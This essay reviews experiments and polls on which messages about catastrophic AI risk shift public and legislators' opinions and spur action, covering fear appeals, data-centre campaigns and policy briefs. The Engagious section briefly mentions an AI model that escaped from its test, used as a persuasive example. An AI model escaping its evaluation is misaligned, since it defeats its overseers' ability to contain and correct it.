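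AI Impacts' early version listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw these, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 gave the same answer. Many who lowered their estimates had just rated the argument as fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and the average shift changed direction. In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points.

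The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the rise, even though it comes from far fewer people. If the 28 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about 1% of the time. In the largest poll, about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

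This evidence, however, comes from comparing polls with different participants, because AI Impacts did not randomly assign people within one poll to see counterarguments or not. Even if the counterarguments caused estimates to fall, they may have worked because they were strong or because they were the last thing people read. One commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which would help separate the two explanations. If people go along with whatever they read last, the reply should push their estimates back up, however good the counterargument was.

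The answer format also affected the results. People's estimates rose and fell more when they answered with a slider, probably because they couldn't find the same spot again. Those who chose from a row of buttons gave much lower initial estimates. AI Impacts suspects that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A difference of a point or two between two surveys could therefore come from the answer format rather than the message.

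The argument about music raised estimates less than most of the others, as it should have, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Here too, how compelling people found an argument was a poor predictor of how much it changed their estimates, at least in polls as rough as these.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. The argument was that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on extinction. Half of the participants already thought the chance was 11% or more, so one commenter suggested that the experts' figure had led them to lower their estimates. If so, the same number could alarm one audience and reassure another, and a communicator would need to know what people already believe before quoting a probability to them.

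In a poll by AI Impacts, the most effective arguments were about human activity getting out of hand, for example through catastrophic tools or the speed of change, and they did better than arguments about AI as a rival species with bad goals. But with about 45 people per argument, the order could easily change in another poll, and AI Impacts calls the work small and scrappy.

Counterarguments did not have the same effect at the Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who raised objections. One was that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Among the 89 people whose responses Kestin and Soares could match, the average estimated probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.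 The survey had asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it may be due to chance. The larger rise among newcomers is more believable, because the groups started with similar estimates and because Ashkinaze and colleagues found the same pattern on other subjects. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Attendees who were surprised by the talk may have decided they had known little beforehand, which would make newcomers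 look more persuadable than they were.

The audience also became more confident in its estimates, including some people whose estimates had not changed. The share who strongly agreed with the 2023 sentence on extinction rose from 73% to 85%. But this was a self-selected audience, and the average attendee already thought before the talk that catastrophe was about as likely as not. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and Kestin was the moderator. A test of someone else's talk would be more convincing, though their roles are no reason to doubt the figures.

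The Harvard audience heard Soares answer the objections, while people in the AI Impacts polls read unanswered objections just before giving their second estimate. That may explain why the Harvard audience moved up and the poll respondents moved down. But the two cases also differed in nearly every other way, including the length of the message and the audience.

### Alarming articles and careful wording

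Between January and May 2026, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested a "Doomsday" packet on 97 Americans, with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. One excerpt suggested that AI's capabilities might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The study kept only people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

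Afterwards, participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. The answers about testing were about 37 times as probable if views had changed as if they had not, and the answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as probable. The evidence favoured no change in views on whether AI would replace human workers and was inconclusive on whether people would lose control of AI.

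Loss of control is the belief that matters most for many extinction warnings, so this result is disappointing for people who hope alarming articles will make the danger clear. Readers can come away with a bad feeling about AI without accepting the claim about loss of control. With only 97 people, though, the experiment could have missed a modest change.

The result on testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading to avoid repetition. If the later questions tended to get more pessimistic answers, confidence would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The other participants read neutral articles and answered the same two sets of questions, so they could have served as a comparison, but the reported test uses only the Doomsday group. The question about AI's overall effect on society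 doesn't have this problem, because its wording stayed the same.

The main part of the study comes closest of these experiments to testing framing alone. Another 718 people read articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half read wording that made the systems sound human, for example that nobody fully understands "how they think". The rest read the same content in mechanical terms, for example that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. The wording had little or no effect on nearly every belief the researchers measured. At least in a single sitting, the articles' claims seem to have mattered much more than how human the wording made the systems sound.

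### Near dates and imagined crises

Changing the predicted date of a risk can also leave opinions largely unchanged. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that experts expected machines to be able to replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineer to nurse. They gave different groups a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060, and showed a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), none of the dates meaningfully changed support for measures such as retraining or a universal basic income.

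Together, the dates made people slightly more worried about unemployment, but only 2060, the furthest away, significantly increased worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption, which is plausible. But the result doesn't show that distant dates work better than near ones. One date's effect can be significant and another's not, even when the difference between them is small enough to be chance.

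This test was about jobs, and a date for extinction might work differently. Still, it's a reason not to assume that a nearer date will make people demand action. Anyone putting a year in a warning's title should probably consider whether readers will believe it, as well as how urgent it sounds.

Imagining a crisis between the United States and China may make people expect more cooperation between them. In a pilot experiment, about half of 42 people from a LessWrong Telegram channel imagined being the American president. Their advisers told them that a Chinese AI was rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military, and recommended an immediate strike. In this group, 38% authorised the strike. Yet the group as a whole then gave higher probabilities than the other participants to cooperation between the two countries over the next century. Its average was 48% against 39% for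 an agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI, and 19% against 13% for a robust mutual pause in AI development.

A combined test of the four questions about cooperation was just significant (p = 0.04), but with about 21 people in each group, a few unusual answers could have produced the difference. The participants also had to make a decision as well as read a story, and LessWrong readers have usually thought about AI risk already. The pilot justifies a larger experiment but supports few conclusions on its own.

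### The alternatives in a poll

When researchers ask about policy after a warning, their results depend on the options they offer. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The poll measured support for federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. It was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models and highest for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation.

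That range of 19 points overstates the effect of wording, because the proposals differed too. A voter can want safety standards without wanting the government to test models for national security. Some questions also made people choose between two policies, while others asked whether they supported or opposed a single one. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support national-security testing (65% to 56%), while Democrats were more likely to support government-led safety standards (67% to 61%).

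The questions about data centres are a cleaner comparison. When the alternative was to allow local data centres with no rules for their AI, 57% of voters chose to ban them. When the alternative was to allow them with safety requirements and other protections, 38% chose the identically worded ban. The difference was larger for a ban on AI more powerful than today's, which 63% preferred to no regulation but 21% preferred to mandatory standards.

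A voter can consistently support a ban in one poll question and reject it in another. Someone who likes mandatory standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will support the ban when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when the alternative is mandatory standards. Campaigns for and against a ban could therefore both quote the same poll honestly and give opposite impressions of what the public wants.

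The choice of question also affects whether an experiment can detect a message's effect. In the same poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, without being told how such a switch would work. A warning could raise that figure by at most 14 points. A question that starts near 50%, with a real downside to each answer, would leave more room for a message to change responses. The AI Policy Institute recruited respondents from panels of people who sign up for online surveys and weighted the answers to match the population, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large differences between questions.

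### A scenario against a statement

None of these experiments compares a full catastrophe scenario with a precise statement of the same claims, and no other published experiment seems to. The closest is Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which used four texts, including Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario and Russell's argument. The fieldwork took place between June 2024, when Aschenbrenner published his text, and February 2025, when Field published the results.

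Field emailed 1,090 people, of whom 111 responded and 87 continued past the reading. Those 87 became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risk, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts' effects did not differ significantly. Participants found Russell's argument the most convincing. Asked what was least plausible about the reading, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

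This is weak evidence that scenarios and arguments work equally well. With about 22 people per text, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if that difference was about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Almost no effect in persuasion research is that large. The texts also made different claims, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of the storytelling.

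To answer the question, a researcher would first need a list of claims. The list might say that companies are automating AI research, that an AI could acquire goals nobody intended, that it could resist being switched off, and that the writer puts the chance of catastrophe within 20 years at 10%. Every text would have to make all of these claims and no others that bear on the risk. The storyteller would probably find it difficult to leave other claims out, because realistic details such as a race with China are also reasons to expect a catastrophe.

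Length is another problem, since a scenario can take an hour to read and a statement takes a minute. Five texts would be enough to separate the effect of length from that of storytelling: a long story, a short story, a long essay, a short statement and an unrelated story as a baseline. Comparing the long story with the long essay would show what storytelling adds, and comparing the essay with the short statement would show what the longer explanation adds. Ideally, several writers would each produce a full set, because with only one, the result might only show that the writer was better at stories than essays.

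Participants should type their probabilities in a text box, since sliders and buttons affect the answers. The researcher should ask participants how familiar they are with AI risk before they read anything, and test afterwards whether they can restate the claims. Some participants should estimate the chance of catastrophe by any route, and others the chance of catastrophe by the specific route in the story they read. If the average estimate for the specific route is higher, the story has led people into the conjunction fallacy. A second survey a month later would show which effects last.

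Many people would give up on the long texts. If the researcher dropped these people from the results, the group given the long story would consist mainly of patient readers who enjoyed it, and the story would look more persuasive than it is. The comparison should therefore include everyone who received a text, whether or not they finished it. Letting another group choose their own text would also show which one people pick.

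The experiment would need about 1,570 people per text, or 7,850 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two texts. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that. Half of each group could then read a reply from a critic. With this many participants, the researcher could tell whether the reply weakens the story's effect more than the essay's only if the difference is about 0.2 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take four times as many people.

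## Which messages move people from concern to action?

People can worry about AI and carry on as before. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use it every week despite their worries about privacy and trust. Campaigners on catastrophic risk want people to do something less convenient, such as writing to a representative, and few have done it. This may be because the campaigners open with extinction, which seems remote from daily life, or because people see nothing they could do that would make a difference.

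### Fear, hope and a way to act

A fear appeal tries to persuade people by frightening them. According to communication researcher Kim Witte's 1992 model, people who hear one first judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can reduce the danger try to do so. People who think they can't reduce it try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

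Pooled experiments broadly support this. In 2000, Witte and Mike Allen reviewed about 100 articles and concluded that strong fear changed behaviour most when efficacy was high and produced the most defensiveness when efficacy was low. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers with over 27,000 participants and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message included something people could do, but they found no conditions in which fear backfired. A stricter 2013 analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In that small set, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

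Most of these experiments concern health, where the frightened person controls the remedy. A smoker who fears lung cancer can stop smoking, but signing a petition can't stop a company from building superintelligence. Extinction warnings therefore tend to combine high threat with low efficacy, which is the worst combination in Witte's model.

In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about existential risk from AI raised perceived risk more than a hopeful message or a mixture of the two. But the hopeful message did the most to raise support for regulating AI, apparently because it also made people more confident that regulation would work.

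Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks regulation would remove a tenth of that risk. They expect regulation to lower the risk by 1 percentage point. A frightening message that doubles their estimate to 20% would raise the expected reduction to 2 points. A hopeful message that leaves their estimate at 10% but convinces them that regulation would halve the risk would raise it to 5 points.

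Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Perhaps people need less trust in officials to support stopping something than to support supervising it. Both fear and hope made people more likely to look for information about AI risks and discuss them.

Climate researchers have tested many more messages, and they too have found that a message's effect depends on the action they want from people. In an experiment described in Scientific American, "doom and gloom" messages were good at getting people to share climate information on social media but had no effect on climate beliefs or policy support. They also reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that planted trees.

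In an American study of 17 approaches with 31,324 participants, positive messages did more to motivate collective action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* gives a likely reason, which is that people cared more about whether an action would bring meaningful change when it was collective, whereas they changed their own habits when it was easy and cared less about whether it did much good. Sharing information may depend on a different factor. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested another 17 approaches on 7,624 people and found that emphasising social relevance did most to get them to share news articles.

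The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends emphasising that people design, run and apply AI systems, so that the public can see how to influence AI and not just be subject to it. A warning that describes only a machine nobody can stop makes that influence harder to see. Adding that a few companies are choosing to build the machine, and that a law could stop them, gives people something to demand.

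### A ranking that put extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues propose changing the subject, a more radical solution than adding a remedy. They argue that campaigners should begin with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children, because three years of prominent extinction warnings had produced no mass movement by November 2025. Philip Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety.

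In a MaxDiff test, 1,063 Americans picked the most and least persuasive messages from six themes. Jobs came first and children second, while weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive more often than as most persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

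Messages about children scored the most consistently, so their success did not depend on a single message. The average for the mental health theme was pulled down by one message, in which someone called AI a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real". Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

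Nobody in the test had to act, and Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give a reason to doubt that the top message, about jobs, would lead to political action. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Someone could find the jobs message the most compelling and respond by retraining instead of contacting a representative.

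A message's average appeal across the whole public may also be the wrong thing to maximise, because most people never campaign for anything. Researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and identified a group they call World Guardians, who often vote and sign petitions. These people worry more about society's future than about their own jobs, and 57% of them are concerned about AI making decisions in war. A message that most people rank low could still appeal to the people most likely to act on it.

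Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction do badly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They acknowledge inferring all three from research on other subjects. The survey didn't test these explanations directly, but its results fit some better than others.

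The idea that people avoid messages about death fits the results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also involve death, did better than messages about inequality, which need not kill anyone. Focus-group participants also kept bringing up the suicides of two teenagers, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer. People may recoil from the thought of their own death but not a stranger's, but a respondent could easily take a message about weapons of mass destruction as a threat to themselves.

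There is just as little evidence on exponential growth, because the survey didn't test how well respondents understood it. Messages about large job losses came first, even though those losses would also depend on AI improving quickly.

Personal relevance explains the results better, because most people have a job, a child or both. But people without children still ranked messages about children second. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although many of them must have retired. They seem to have been thinking of other people they cared about, which goes beyond connecting information to oneself.

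### The Social Change Lab trial

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial that tested 11 arguments on 3,467 people and measured their willingness to act. AI's environmental impact was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, job losses were a much weaker one and extinction was the weakest. The lab gives a short account of the trial in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026).

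*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, adds that the participants were British adults and that, on an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

These scores are not percentages of people. Neither account explains how the lab calculated them, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the strongest argument at 100 and scored the others relative to it. If so, the index shows the arguments' relative strength but not the size of their effects. Suppose environmental harms made people 10 percentage points more likely to act. Extinction's score of 14 would then mean that it made them 1.4 points more likely to act. If environmental harms had added only 2 points, extinction would have added about 0.3, and the scores would be the same. The choice of argument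 would matter a great deal to a campaign in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

The post also reports that over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. This is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing during a survey takes little effort. But neither account breaks the figure down by argument. If the lab divided people evenly among the 11 arguments, each group had about 315 people. With about 27% signing, a difference of less than 7 points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

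Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The lab randomised what people read, not how angry they became, so anger may have made people act, or people already inclined to act may have been quicker to get angry. If anger does cause action, that would help explain the ranking, because a new data centre has an owner to blame, whereas extinction by a future machine sounds more like a natural disaster. People who warn of extinction can blame someone too, as Jacob Coxon did, but nobody seems to have tested whether extinction warnings that provoke anger lead to more action than those that provoke fear.

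The lab's result will please the Climate Emergency Fund, which the lab's funding proposal on Manifund lists as a recent funder. According to Waging Nonviolence, the fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. However, Social Change Lab registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to adjust an analysis to get a preferred answer.

Its trial and the American ranking test used different methods in different countries, but extinction came last in both. Jobs had less consistent results, ranking first in the American test and scoring 58 in the trial. The American test had no environmental theme, so we can't tell whether data centres would have beaten jobs there too.

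### Data centres and marches

The forum post reports the same pattern outside the laboratory. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to a London protest in February 2026, its biggest ever according to the post. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and ended the project.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because marching through London takes much longer than signing a petition. The count of 300 marchers is also uncertain. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) describes "thousands" of people at a march on 28 February by PauseAI and two other groups. The 300 may be PauseAI's share of that crowd, or one of the two counts may be wrong.

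Opposition to data centres is strong. Waging Nonviolence cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. In Seattle, residents sent more than 96,000 emails to the city council, which adopted a moratorium. *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, a petition to Parliament by the British campaigner Pownall, calls for a national review of environmental effects. It passed 10,000 signatures within three days in October 2026 and later reached 28,882.

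People can win these fights, which may motivate them as much as the subject does. In 2021 Meta proposed a data centre near Zeewolde, a Dutch town of just over 22,000 people. Residents petitioned, and climate activists occupied the council building. The council approved the project anyway, but its opponents won the next local election, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and the company gave up in July 2022. At each stage, opponents had a particular official or vote to influence. People who want to prevent extinction from AI usually have no similar local decision to influence.

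### Has concern about losing control collapsed?

According to the forum post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while extinction warnings increased. If true, this would suggest that the warnings were not even making people worry, let alone act.

But Trippenbach and colleagues, who used the same foundation's research, describe concern about loss of control as "holding steady", with around 60% of people concerned in various polls. They cite a 2023 British government survey and Seismic's 2025 report. The two descriptions can't both be right about the same question. The foundation ran its five-country survey in June 2025, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier survey that may have covered other countries or used other wording. For instance, asking people to pick their main worries from a list would give a much lower figure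 than asking whether they are concerned at all.

The post's claim that concern has halved shouldn't count as evidence against extinction warnings. Establishing a trend requires asking comparable people the same question twice, and the post doesn't show that anyone did. Later polls also show no sign of a collapse, since 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival in September 2026.

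### Company leaders and a real incident

Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction warnings, in which case better evidence won't help. But a convincing example might help if the problem is that people don't believe the warnings. The dial tests Engagious ran in July and August 2026 suggest that disbelief is at least part of the problem.

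Both rounds used a script that started with problems people already had, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered catastrophic risks and ended with government measures. In July the script cited warnings by three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced them with the story of the AI model that had escaped from its test that summer. According to Engagious, the change made the script considerably more persuasive, and warnings about future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering.

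The incident reminded participants of *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, but this doesn't seem to have made the argument less believable, perhaps because the August script admitted that the subject sounds like science fiction. The tests had no comparison group, so such a script should still be tested in a controlled experiment.

In July, participants supported all six proposed measures, including government testing, compulsory incident reporting and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaign for those measures doesn't need to convince people that AI could kill everyone. It may still need to convince them that the measures are urgent, because a voter can agree with a measure and never think about it again.

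Participants also differed in what might stop them from acting. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or governments to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. These are all doubts about efficacy, and describing the danger in more alarming terms would not resolve them.

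### Warnings as advertising

It may not always matter who delivers a message. In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur found that negative messages raised support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies, and that having a scientist or a journalist as the messenger made very little difference. But neither scientists nor journalists sell AI, and people may well treat the head of an AI company differently because they can see a motive.

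Many people already distrust AI companies. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of them. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that extinction warnings help to sell AI. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe that their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that way. Serazio suggests that such warnings also make AI seem more than capable of everyday tasks like handling work emails. He thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not the person giving it intends to sell anything.

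This is a reasonable argument about how a warning may sound, but it isn't evidence about the danger. A company might give the same warning to exaggerate the power of a harmless product or to alert people to a dangerous one. The argument also applies more to some messengers than others. A chief executive who warns of extinction and keeps building has something to gain. Coxon gave up his job and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". University researchers who own no shares in AI companies have even less to gain.

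Even so, campaigners can lose support if people merely suspect a sales pitch. One reader of the forum post thought the extinction arguments were wrong and refused to join a movement based solely on them, partly because it would feed AI companies' marketing hype, but would join one about harms that are already visible. The most famous names may therefore be a poor choice for a suspicious audience. Engagious' results are consistent with this, although the incident might have persuaded conservatives even if Musk, Altman and Amodei had stayed in the script.

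### Winning support for the wrong remedy

People who act because of a nearby harm usually want a remedy for that harm. In Uruguay, Google planned to cool a data centre with 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. After a campaign, it went ahead with a smaller project that didn't use water cooling. The change helped people short of water, but it didn't make any AI system safer. The table gives other possible mismatches.

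| Complaint | A remedy that might satisfy it | A remedy that also bears on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre uses too much water | A different cooling system | A limit on computing power for the largest AI systems |
| Chatbots harm teenagers | A minimum age | Independent safety tests before release |
| AI replaces workers | Retraining or income support | Restrictions on building AI that can do every job |

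Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns for the remedies in the middle column will lead to those in the right column. A scandal about teenagers and chatbots could lead to compulsory testing, audits and whistleblower protection, all of which could later apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this with air quality, biodiversity and energy security, which were separate issues before people grouped them as "the environment". But they warn that a campaign could stall at age limits or symbolic bans, which might calm the public without giving regulators new ways to deal with catastrophic risks.

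The forum post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The Act was passed after the death of Molly Russell, a teenager whose father campaigned about harmful material on Instagram, and it went far beyond the content she had seen. It imposed duties on platforms and created an oversight system that ministers can expand. That makes the hoped-for route plausible, but the Act still concerns harm to users, and the post concedes that the overlap with rules for the most advanced AI is its least proven claim.

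A message that attracts more supporters can still lead fewer people to demand a particular policy. Suppose a message about data centres brings in 10,000 people, 5% of whom also demand independent testing of advanced AI, and a message about extinction brings in 1,500, 60% of whom do. The extinction message has produced 900 people who demand testing, and the data centre message 500. These numbers are invented. No published test has measured the real ones, because researchers usually count how many people act and not what they go on to ask for.

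Campaigners may also find a movement hard to direct once it exists. Leicht warns in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety advocates who try to create popular pressure are "summoning spirits" they can't control. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that nobody should build a public movement narrowly around AI safety, but they think policymakers won't resist the technology lobby without some kind of public pressure.

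Leading with nearby harms can also be dishonest. A campaigner who thinks jobs and extinction both matter can choose which to mention first, but one who cares only about extinction and talks only about jobs is recruiting people for a cause they haven't heard about, and may lose them when they find out. The Engagious script avoids this problem by moving openly from present problems to future ones.

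### After the September warnings

The events of autumn 2026 count against the idea that most people will dismiss extinction warnings. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, safety campaigners were turning to social video creators in April, after donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". Five months later, Coxon's posts about AI killing everyone reached well over 100 million views, though they did not lead with jobs, children or data centres.

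But attention and concern come before action. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of warnings, measured concern about AI's impact, which people can feel without thinking of extinction. The American polls from September also measured concern. In May and June, only 6% of voters named AI among their top two issues, and a large increase in concern would not necessarily change that.

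Concern has grown among American liberals but hardly changed among conservatives. The forum post warns that if one party adopts AI safety as its cause, the other will turn against it. Data centres are less likely to divide the parties for now, because Republicans, Democrats and independents all oppose having one nearby.

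## What persuades policymakers?

Policymakers read only part of what campaigners send them. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey in which policymakers said that, of the material they received, they read 27% in detail and never got to 35%.

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what gets policymakers' attention when the subject is AI. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators' offices. Each office was randomly assigned one of six emails, all of which included an invitation to a webinar. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet. The rest, used as a baseline, only described the think tank and linked to its website.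 Each type came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Offices were 28% more likely to engage with expert information than with the baseline email, and 34% more likely to engage with a story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical version did as well as the economic one, whatever the legislator's party.

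These increases are in clicks and attendance, and a legislator who clicks on a story about facial recognition may still vote against regulating it. Some of the clicks may also have come from aides. Part of the increase may be curiosity, because the baseline email linked to an organisation's website, which is duller than a story or a fact sheet. None of the emails was about extinction, so the results may not apply to warnings about it.

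Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, and so did legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out the dilemma that the legislatures with the least access to information are also the hardest to reach.

Politicians seem to respond to statistics at least as readily as to public opinion when an election is close. *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To* describes an experiment in which researchers emailed Danish candidates about four weeks before an election, offering a report on climate change or public schools. Each email highlighted statistics, public opinion, rival parties' attention to the issue or news coverage. According to a summary by PoliSciData, 26.9% of candidates clicked when the email highlighted statistics and 26.5% when it highlighted public opinion, and fewer clicked when it highlighted rival parties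 or news coverage. None of the emails told a story, so the experiment didn't test whether a story would have drawn more clicks.

### Stories and figures in policy briefs

Stories that persuade voters can fail to persuade legislators. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe et al., 2021) surveyed 623 American state legislators in late 2019 about childcare subsidies and related policies. Some read a story about Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who couldn't find affordable care for their two children. Others read the same case without the couple, a combination of the two, or nothing.

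The story did not measurably change support for the policies. But legislators who read it were less inclined than those who read nothing to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask a staffer for a brief, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. This negative effect may not be real, because it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044) in a study with several outcomes, and only about 8% of the legislators invited were included in the analysis. It's safer to conclude that the story didn't help. In a separate study that autumn, the story had raised support among the general public.

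Winett and colleagues offer several explanations. Legislators have to find the money, negotiate with one another and defend their past votes. They also use stories to promote their own policies, which may make them suspicious of other people's. Most of their legislatures had recently dealt with childcare, so few of them were probably new to the issue.

That may be why the AI stories did better. In 2021 most state legislators had no record on AI to defend, and a story can interest people in a subject they have no position on. If so, stories about AI will probably become less useful with legislators as the subject becomes more familiar and partisan. But the two experiments also measured different things, and clicking on a link takes much less commitment than promising to introduce a policy.

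Dodson and colleagues compared briefs on a less partisan subject, the use of zoning rules to reduce obesity. They randomly assigned 331 local officials to read a conventional brief, a story, a brief that presented the risks in simple numbers and pictures, or a mixture of story and numbers. About 42% said they were likely to use the brief, with no clear difference between the four versions. But 58.5% of those who read the conventional brief thought it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 31.7% of those who read the story. That difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the seven questions the officials answered about each brief. So a story can be as easy to understand and as believable as a conventional brief but less likely to give officials what they consider a strong reason to act.

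The better format for a policy brief may depend on the reader's job. Ashcraft, Quinn and Brownson (2020), in *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, describe a study in which legislative staff preferred to use and share briefs built on stories, while legislators were more likely to use and share those built on data. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* covers what appears to be the same experiment and reports almost no difference overall, with every brief averaging between 3.3 and 3.4 out of 5. Both findings can be true, because opposite preferences can cancel out in an average. One study of health briefs is too little to base a campaign on, and I expect many staff also want the data, because they have to check it.

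Officials also want information about their own area. In the zoning study, 92% said data on local impact was important in deciding what to work on, 92% said the same of constituents' needs and opinions, and 89% said it of cost-effectiveness. But when Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed state legislators about child maltreatment for *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, including the costs to the legislators' own state raised engagement only among Democrats, as Dodson and colleagues report.

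A warning of extinction can't meet these preferences directly. Estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill wouldn't differ usefully between Ohio and Indiana, and there is no record of what prevention costs per life saved. A campaigner can give local figures for data centres or cyberattacks, but those are evidence about other problems.

### ControlAI's meetings with parliamentarians

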